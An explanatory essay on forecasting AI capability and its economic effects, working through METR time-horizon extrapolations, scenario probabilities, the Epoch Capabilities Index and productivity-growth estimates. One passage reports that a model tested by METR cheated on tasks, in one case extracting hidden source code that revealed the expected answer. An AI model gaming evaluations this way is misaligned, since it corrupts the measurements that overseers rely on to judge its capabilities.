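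Even a carefully worded forecast can require judgment to settle. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what counted as "regularly" or as a "restaurant", and the bet needed an arbiter.

A vote also makes forecasts harder to interpret. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first presented its disputed figure of 23% for rapid AI progress as the average expert's probability that the world in 2030 would best match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard and then titotal, the physicist who had criticised the *AI 2027* model, noticed that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030.

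Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. A second panellist might see only a 5% chance of rapid progress but expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" either way. Both would answer 26%, so nobody could tell from that number what either of them believed. The first panellist's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 26% if the score uses squared errors, as the panel's did, but 10% if it uses absolute errors.

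The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction couldn't fix answers from forecasters who had misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so, and others may have too. Bouchard also objected that the panel had only three scenarios to choose from and no way to reject them all.

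The institute reasonably used a vote because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it something to score forecasts against. titotal suggested asking for each panellist's own probability as well as a prediction of the vote, so that readers learn what panellists believe and the institute can still score their forecasts. The later AGI question is clearer because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree, but they still had to predict their colleagues' judgement as well as AI's progress.

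### Scenarios, likely paths and median dates

A scenario follows one path in detail, while a forecast assigns probabilities across possible outcomes. A scenario's date can be years earlier than its author's median, even if the author thinks the scenario is the most likely path. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, at one point had a median AGI date of around 2031.

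The two can differ. For example, suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives AGI the following chances of arriving in each year, and splits the remaining 47% between later years and "never".

| Year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in that year | 4% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Chance by the end of that year | 4% | 19% | 31% | 40% | 47% | 53% |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AGI is 2027, but the median is 2031. The median is later because AGI could arrive at most a couple of years before 2027 but many decades after it. If 2027 passed without AGI, that would hardly count against this forecaster, who gave that outcome an 81% chance, but it would count heavily against someone who had put 90% on AGI by then. Either of them could have written a scenario set in 2027, so it helps to find the author's probabilities before the date arrives.

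### Multiplying the steps

Adding a detail to a scenario can make it more convincing, but it can never make it more likely. The probability of two events both happening is no higher than the probability of either one (the conjunction rule). If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

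The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even professional forecasters can rate a prediction as more likely when it includes more details. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the result to futurists who add many details to their predictions.

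No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may also have alerted the second group to a danger the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. Either way, adding one plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, and a detailed AI scenario contains dozens.

The 11% chance of all ten steps happening also depends on the steps being independent, and in AI scenarios they are often correlated. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research turns out to be easy and a 25% chance that it turns out to be hard. Each step has a 98% chance of happening if research is easy and a 26% chance if it is hard. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is about 0.75 × 0.98¹⁰, or 61%. Anyone who multiplies the steps' probabilities therefore needs to explain what each 80% assumes. If it is the chance of a step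 *given that all the earlier steps have happened*, the chance of all ten is 11% however closely the steps are linked, because the figures already allow for the links.

A scenario can also be wrong in detail but right about the direction. If an outcome can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 6% chance, it has a 30% chance overall, even though each way is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps as more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. Such people may overrate a vivid scenario while underrating its general outcome.

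Authors can reasonably say they were right about the direction but wrong about the details only if they stated the direction in advance. The crisis that Citrini Research imagined for June 2028 is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. But the firm could define its direction as US unemployment above 8% that month, according to the first official figure. If that figure were 5%, Citrini could not reasonably say it had been right about the direction.

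## Extending a trend in AI capability

The capability question in the previous section was whether METR would report, by the end of 2028, an AI system that completes 40-hour software tasks with at least 80% success. METR has measured systems released since 2019, so a forecaster can answer by extending a trend. The calculation is short, but it is much harder to decide which trend to extend and how far to trust it.

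### How METR measures the time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or fail.

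AI systems succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. METR (2026) sets out the equation in an analysis of its modelling assumptions. For a task that takes a person time *t*, it is equivalent to

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the probability of success is one half when *t* equals *h*, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

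Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file. The highest are for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.8, so the curve gives the model a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 34% chance of completing a 40-hour one. The 34% figure is an extrapolation, because none of the tasks used to fit the curve takes a person more than 30 hours.

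A three-hour horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the AI works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### Working out a date

Going from 3.1 hours to 40 is a 12.9-fold increase, or about 3.7 doublings (log₂ 12.9). That would take about 15 months at one doubling every four months, and about 26 months at one every seven. METR published the 3.1-hour figure in May 2026, so the 40-hour system would arrive in August 2027 or July 2028, both before the end-of-2028 deadline. It would arrive after the deadline only if the doubling time exceeded about eight and a half months.

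Whether the estimated doubling time is four or seven months depends largely on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, and METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 3.1 to 40 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 24 months | April 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | September 2027 |
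| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | April 2027 |

Metavert reports a later fit that puts the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Recent data are more relevant if companies have changed how they build AI, but there are fewer of them. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, notes that METR relied on only six data points when it first suggested, in 2025, that progress had sped up.

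An error in the starting value has a limited effect on the forecast date. The confidence interval for the 3.1-hour estimate runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. At a four-month doubling time, starting from either end moves the date by only four or five months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten, arrival dates would move by about two years.

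By 20 November 2026, the four-month rate implied an 80% horizon of about 9 hours and the seven-month rate about 6 hours. These predictions are difficult to check. METR's data file had no 80% figure newer than May's when Metavert read it in early October. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) put the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, and considered none of these figures robust. The four-month trend implied about 23 hours at that point, so a forecaster could place the model well below the trend or far above it, depending on how they counted the cheating.

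METR's newest results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, which is consistent with either doubling time. Figures from the new suite need care because changing the tasks changes old models' scores. METR's previous revision raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57%.

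### When the doubling time itself changes

A constant doubling time produces an exponential curve, but the doubling time may be shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, *n* doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. The table compares this curve with one that has a constant doubling time, both starting from 3.1 hours.

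| 80% horizon | Constant four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 15 months | 13 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 37 months | 25 months |
| Unlimited | never | 40 months |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the date for a 40-hour horizon, but it brings the date for a working-year horizon forward by a full year. The last row follows because the doubling times keep getting shorter and never add up to more than 40 months. An unlimited horizon could make sense because people also fail more often at longer tasks. If an AI system's success rate fell no faster than theirs, there might be no task length at which it did worse than they did. A comment on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calls an unlimited horizon plausible but warns that the trend in the steepness of the curve is noisy, and recommends extrapolating the horizon itself.

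The timeline model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a curve like this. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objected that such a curve leads to early dates almost wherever it starts. The same objection applies to the curve in the table. If it started at 3.1 seconds instead of 3.1 hours, it would reach a working year after 36 months, only 11 months later than before. With a constant doubling time, the same change would add almost four years. Evidence about what AI can do today therefore barely changes the forecast, and the early dates come mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also argued that the curve fitted the historical data poorly and was given little justification.

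The authors revised the model but defended the curve's general shape. Their main argument was that the skills needed for one-year and two-year tasks differ less than those needed for one-hour and two-hour tasks, so later doublings should be easier. That is a reason to expect some acceleration, but it does not establish that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 3%. At 3%, the time to an unlimited horizon would be 133 months instead of 40.

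The early data supported the critics. In August 2025 tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached 4 hours at 80% success by the end of that year, while the newly released GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. The best models of late 2025 reached about an hour. Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in spring 2026, so the line was too early, but apparently only by months.

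Growth can also follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. METR doesn't fit one because it has seen no sign of slowing, and small differences in early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For example, three curves could start at 3.1 hours with the same underlying growth rate, one with no ceiling, one with a ceiling of 80 hours and one with a ceiling of 30. After four months they would be at 6.2, 6.0 and 5.6 hours, and METR's measurements are far too imprecise to tell them apart. But the first would reach 40 hours in 15 months and the second in 18 or 19, while the third would never reach it.

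METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. That is a good reason to use an exponential as the default, though progress can quickly overtake a default forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast for problems that models solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

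### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version relied on METR's time horizon, an approach in which the project later listed two serious weaknesses. The first is that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The second is that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate.

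In mid-2026 they therefore added two other ways of setting the model, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI). They gave uplift the most weight. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

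This method has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, but its starting value is much less certain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly the lowest plausible value for uplift. Starting from 1.04 instead of his figure of 2 more than doubles the wait, to 44 months. He based the 2 partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up, and he acknowledged that they probably overestimate it.

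Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The model's dates are also conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

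### A second measure of capability

The time horizon covers mostly software tasks from one organisation's test suite. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided that enough of the benchmarks overlap.

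Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend. The five-point gain equals about four months of progress at the old rate. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The jump is less likely to be a quirk of one model now that two companies have reached the same level, although both scores came from the same benchmarks.

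If the jump in the best score was a single step and the old rate resumes, the best score in November 2027 will be about 188. If the rate has doubled, it will be about 202. Forecasters can't tell which is right from one new record, but two or three more would be enough.

It is also unclear what an ECI score of 202 would mean, whereas a 40-hour horizon at least describes a kind of task. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. Claims about acceleration therefore depend on the scale. Scores of 100, 110 and 120 show steady progress, but squaring them and dividing by 100 gives 100, 121 and 144, which keeps the models in the same order and makes progress appear to accelerate. Lewis's argument does not affect a forecast of the score itself, but it undermines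 the inference from "the score is rising twice as fast" to "AI is improving twice as fast".

### How far to trust the measurements

METR's weakest data are on long tasks, which matter most for a 40-hour forecast. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that produced the 3.1-hour figure, 31 take a person 8 hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those. It estimated the rest, and its own analysis suggests that one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. Only 5 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. A test is saturated when the best systems pass almost every task, so their scores no longer show which is more capable.

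The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change a result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that 14 prompts dominated discussion of AI in 2025, and that a company could improve its score, perhaps inadvertently, because the topics are public.

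These problems affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still change if METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which has not been tested. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the horizons of newer models would be underestimated.

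*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Horizons rose through that range in 2023 and 2024, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But the growth continued afterwards. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 2 hours in April 2025 and Mythos Preview had one of 17.4 hours a year later, a doubling time of just under four months.

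Success on METR's tasks may not carry over to paid work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people share the graph to suggest AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, not to what an employee who already knows the project could do. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

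The November update tested judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster can therefore extend the time-horizon trend with some confidence for well-specified software work, but needs separate evidence for work that depends on judgment.

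### What keeps a trend going

Capability trends continue because companies keep adding computing power, data and money, and keep finding better methods. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the rapid growth since 2024 came partly from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies used little computing power for it at first, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the total, the computing power used for it can grow only as fast as the total, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

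Data could become a limit in a similar way. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. Progress could therefore stay fast on the tasks that METR can score automatically and slow down on others.

Spending on AI can't grow at recent rates indefinitely. If a training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year (invented figures), a run would cost about $2.2 trillion after seven years, roughly 7% of US GDP. So far, revenue has helped pay for the growth. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. A lack of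 money therefore seems unlikely to stop a trend within two years, but it could well do so within ten.

AI may also speed up the search for better methods. METR investigated this at Anthropic, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the main finding. On an internal version of the ECI, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

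Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Capability depends on computing power as well as methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten times. If better models then speed up research further, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and she writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

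The first step of that argument is less certain than the arithmetic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that results from public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. If the speed-up is only 1.3 times, the case for rapid compounding is much weaker. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for thinking AI caused the acceleration.

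### Assuming that AI stays as it is

Erdil argues that a forecast based only on what AI can already do is also an extrapolation, and a poor one, because it assumes that capabilities will stay flat after rising steeply. His main example is Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Acemoglu started from research suggesting that large language models could affect about 20% of US work, measured by wages. He then assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that work, a figure from a study of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of all work.

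Erdil considers the result reasonable for a technology no broader than the language models of the time. But the forecast covers ten years, while both percentages reflect abilities and costs at one moment. If each rose to 60% (an invented figure), AI would affect 36% of work, and the gain would be almost eight times as large even if the saving on each task stayed the same.

Earlier forecasts made similar assumptions. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 study in which Frey and Osborne argued that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules. Within a decade, language models were doing many tasks that nobody had written rules for. This is a good reason not to assume that AI will stay the same, but we can't tell from it how fast AI will improve.

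A trend deserves the most trust when it has many data points and a known cause, when its inputs can keep growing until the forecast date, and when the forecast is short compared with the record behind it. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the 50% horizon doubled about eight times. Reaching 40 hours at 80% success takes 3.7 more doublings, and AI companies can probably pay for the growth in inputs over that period. A forecast of 40-hour software tasks by the end of 2028 is therefore well supported, provided that METR or somebody else can still measure them. Reaching a working year at the same success rate takes more than nine doublings, which is more than in the whole record, so a precise date for year-long tasks is mostly a guess about the shape of the curve.

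## Extending a trend in economic data

METR's record of AI capability begins in 2019, while estimates of US output per person go back to 1870. Output per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, or roughly twentyfold in total. Total output has grown faster because the population also grew. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year and productivity by about 2% since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Extending the 2% trend in 1900, 1950 or 1990 would have given a close forecast of growth over the following decades.

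### The case for continuity

Growth in output per person continued to average 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. People at the time rightly thought these technologies were revolutionary, but none of them permanently raised the growth rate. The trend already includes their effects. Without electricity and engines, growth would probably have slowed as the gains from steam ran out. AI may likewise keep growth near 2% for another few decades. If so, a forecaster who adds AI's effect to the trend counts new technology twice.

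Economists have two main explanations for why faster technological change hasn't brought faster economic growth. The first is that new ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grew no faster. The second is that the industries that improve most tend to shrink as a share of the economy. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, so another doubling of farm productivity would hardly raise productivity overall. The usual baseline forecasts for US growth, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, largely extend the past trend and allow for slower workforce growth.

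The steady average hides some variation. Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) divides the record into three periods.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per person | Yearly growth in output per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8% | 1.6% |

Output per hour grew one percentage point faster for fifty years, while factories electrified and cars spread. Growth in output per person rose less because people also worked shorter hours. The record is consistent with technology raising growth, but the largest sustained rise was about one percentage point. That is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of 18% or 30% growth, but only a weak one to doubt a forecast of 3%.

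The record also provides less evidence than its length suggests, because it covers many years but few comparable technologies. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers all failed to double growth per person. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives a fourth technology a 1 in 5 chance of doubling growth. With six failures instead of three, the chance would be 1 in 8. A forecaster who puts the chance close to zero needs an argument that AI resembles those technologies in whatever kept growth steady.

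Growth may not stay at 2%. It held at that rate while research effort rose 23-fold, so extending the trend assumes that effort will keep rising. If research depends on people, effort can't keep rising that fast for long, and growth may slow. If AI can do research, effort could rise much faster than before.

### A longer history, with worse data

Economic growth has sped up over the past thousand years. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated in *The World Economy* (2001) that world output grew by about 0.15% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.3% from 1500 to 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870 and almost 5% from 1950 to 1973. An economist in 1800 who extended the trend of the previous three centuries would have failed to predict the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution.

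In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population growth speeds up as population rises because more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. This feedback loop ended in the twentieth century, when richer parents began to have fewer children. The forecasts of very high growth depend on AI research restoring it.

Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, however, so Maddison multiplied rough population estimates by incomes that he mostly assumed to be near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration, and that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution may fit the history equally well. If growth accelerated smoothly for millennia, a further acceleration from AI would continue the pattern, and the slower world growth since 1973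 is the exception. If there was one jump, history contains a single precedent, which shows that growth rates can change but not when they will. In both cases growth has changed pace before, so it need not stay at 2%.

### Acemoglu's calculation step by step

A forecaster can also estimate AI's effect from individual tasks. In 2024, Acemoglu calculated the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work.

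1. AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all tasks, from the shares already described (20% exposed, 23% of those profitable to automate).
2. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%, an average from early experiments.
3. Labour makes up about 57% of costs, so total costs on those tasks fall by 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4%.
4. The gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71% over ten years.

Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones. His estimate has barely changed since, and *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts it at roughly 0.55%. His estimate for GDP is higher because more productive firms also invest more. MIT reports it as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

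The arithmetic is sound, so the argument is about the inputs. The other rows in this table use invented ones.

| Tasks exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour-cost saving | TFP gain in ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 points |
| 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.14 points |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 3.1% | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 5.7% | 0.6 points |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 16.4% | 1.5 points |

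None of the inputs in the fourth row is extreme, but together they multiply the result by eight. Published estimates differ for the same reason. Cunningham reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) describes Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 points, which uses data on what people do with Claude. Those people chose tasks they expected AI to help with, so the savings may not carry over to other work.

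Several low estimates also share an input. An IMF study of Europe (0.2 points a year) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's study of the United States (0.15 points) both used Acemoglu's 23% figure, so their agreement with his estimate is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be.

Erdil's objection that Acemoglu assumes AI will not improve applies to the method itself, because none of its inputs depends on how capable AI becomes during the decade. The IMF economists looked only five years ahead because the method does not capture longer-term transformation. Penn Wharton lets the labour-cost saving rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades but keeps the 23% figure unchanged.

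The method also leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* considers the omission of faster research the most serious, arguing that even a moderate shift towards AI-based research could double productivity growth. The formula also works well only for small changes. If AI did all work at no cost, the formula would give a gain of 57%, but an economy whose costs fell by 57% could produce more than twice as much for the same cost, even before investing any of the savings.

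### How long adoption takes

New technology usually shows up in productivity figures long after it goes on sale. A timeline from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2026) dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the transformation of factories by electric motors to the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. That often required a new building, and many owners waited until the old one wore out.

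Firms invested heavily in information technology between the 1970s and 1990s without becoming noticeably more efficient, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. If AI takes as long as computers did, the forecast can depend heavily on the starting date. The gains would arrive in the late 2040s if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but they are already due if we count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s.

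The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption seems to be getting shorter. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after invention on average, but adopted newer ones sooner. Steamships took roughly a century, while personal computers and the internet took less than 20 years. Part of this apparent trend comes from the limits of the data, because a technology invented in 1983 can't show a 40-year lag in data that end in the early 2000s. But AI has spread quickly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that 46% of US adults in one survey used large language models at work by mid-2025.

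AI reaches people through computers and networks they already own, so a lag as long as electricity's seems unlikely. However, those 46% are more like factory owners who bought one large motor than those who rebuilt their factories. Reorganizing a hospital or an insurance company around AI could still take many years, and early use is a poor predictor of how many.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising work takes time and money before it raises output, and official statistics count these inputs but miss much of what they produce. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who together make 100 units an hour. It moves 10 of them to redesigning its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90 units while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new procedures are a valuable asset, but official statistics don't count them as output. Three years later, all 100 workers are back in production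 and make 120 units an hour. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the earlier work. On a graph, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this idea. According to aleximas's summary of their results in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would make the level of US TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure.

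The J-curve explains how weak productivity can come before a boom, but productivity would look just as weak if the firm's redesign were a waste of money. The J-curve becomes a testable forecast only when its supporters name a date by which productivity should rise. They also need to explain why US output per hour, unlike the firm's, has risen during the years of heavy AI investment.

### What the data showed in late 2026

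US output per hour rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak decade to roughly its long-run average. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but quarterly figures are noisy. Manufacturing output per hour fell slightly over the year.

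The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the first estimate for the year, which was later raised by 0.3 points. That revision is about four times the yearly effect that Acemoglu expects from AI. If he is right, AI's contribution will be too small to see in the national total.

Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown more slowly than output per hour. Investment explains much of the difference, since workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if nobody finds a better way to use labour and equipment together. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has switched to a period of high productivity growth. At the end of 2025, the estimate was 57% using output per hour and 21% using TFP. Business investment in AI has surged, which shows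 that firms expect large returns, but this investment can raise output per hour even if the returns never come.

According to aleximas, Jason Furman, who had been more doubtful, now agrees with Brynjolfsson that productivity data reflect a boost from AI. Furman calculated that output per hour was 2.2% above what the CBO had forecast in January 2020. Remote work and a changed mix of industries could also have contributed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 2.2% came from AI.

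Estimates of business adoption depend on what counts as adoption. Fewer than 5% of US firms used AI in early 2024, according to an OECD study that Cunningham summarises. In a later survey of nearly 750 corporate finance chiefs, more than half said their firms had invested in AI. Their answers implied that AI had raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. They expected those effects to roughly double in 2026. Even in the lower group, the gains for 2025 and 2026 would add up to about 1.2%, more than Acemoglu's total for ten years.

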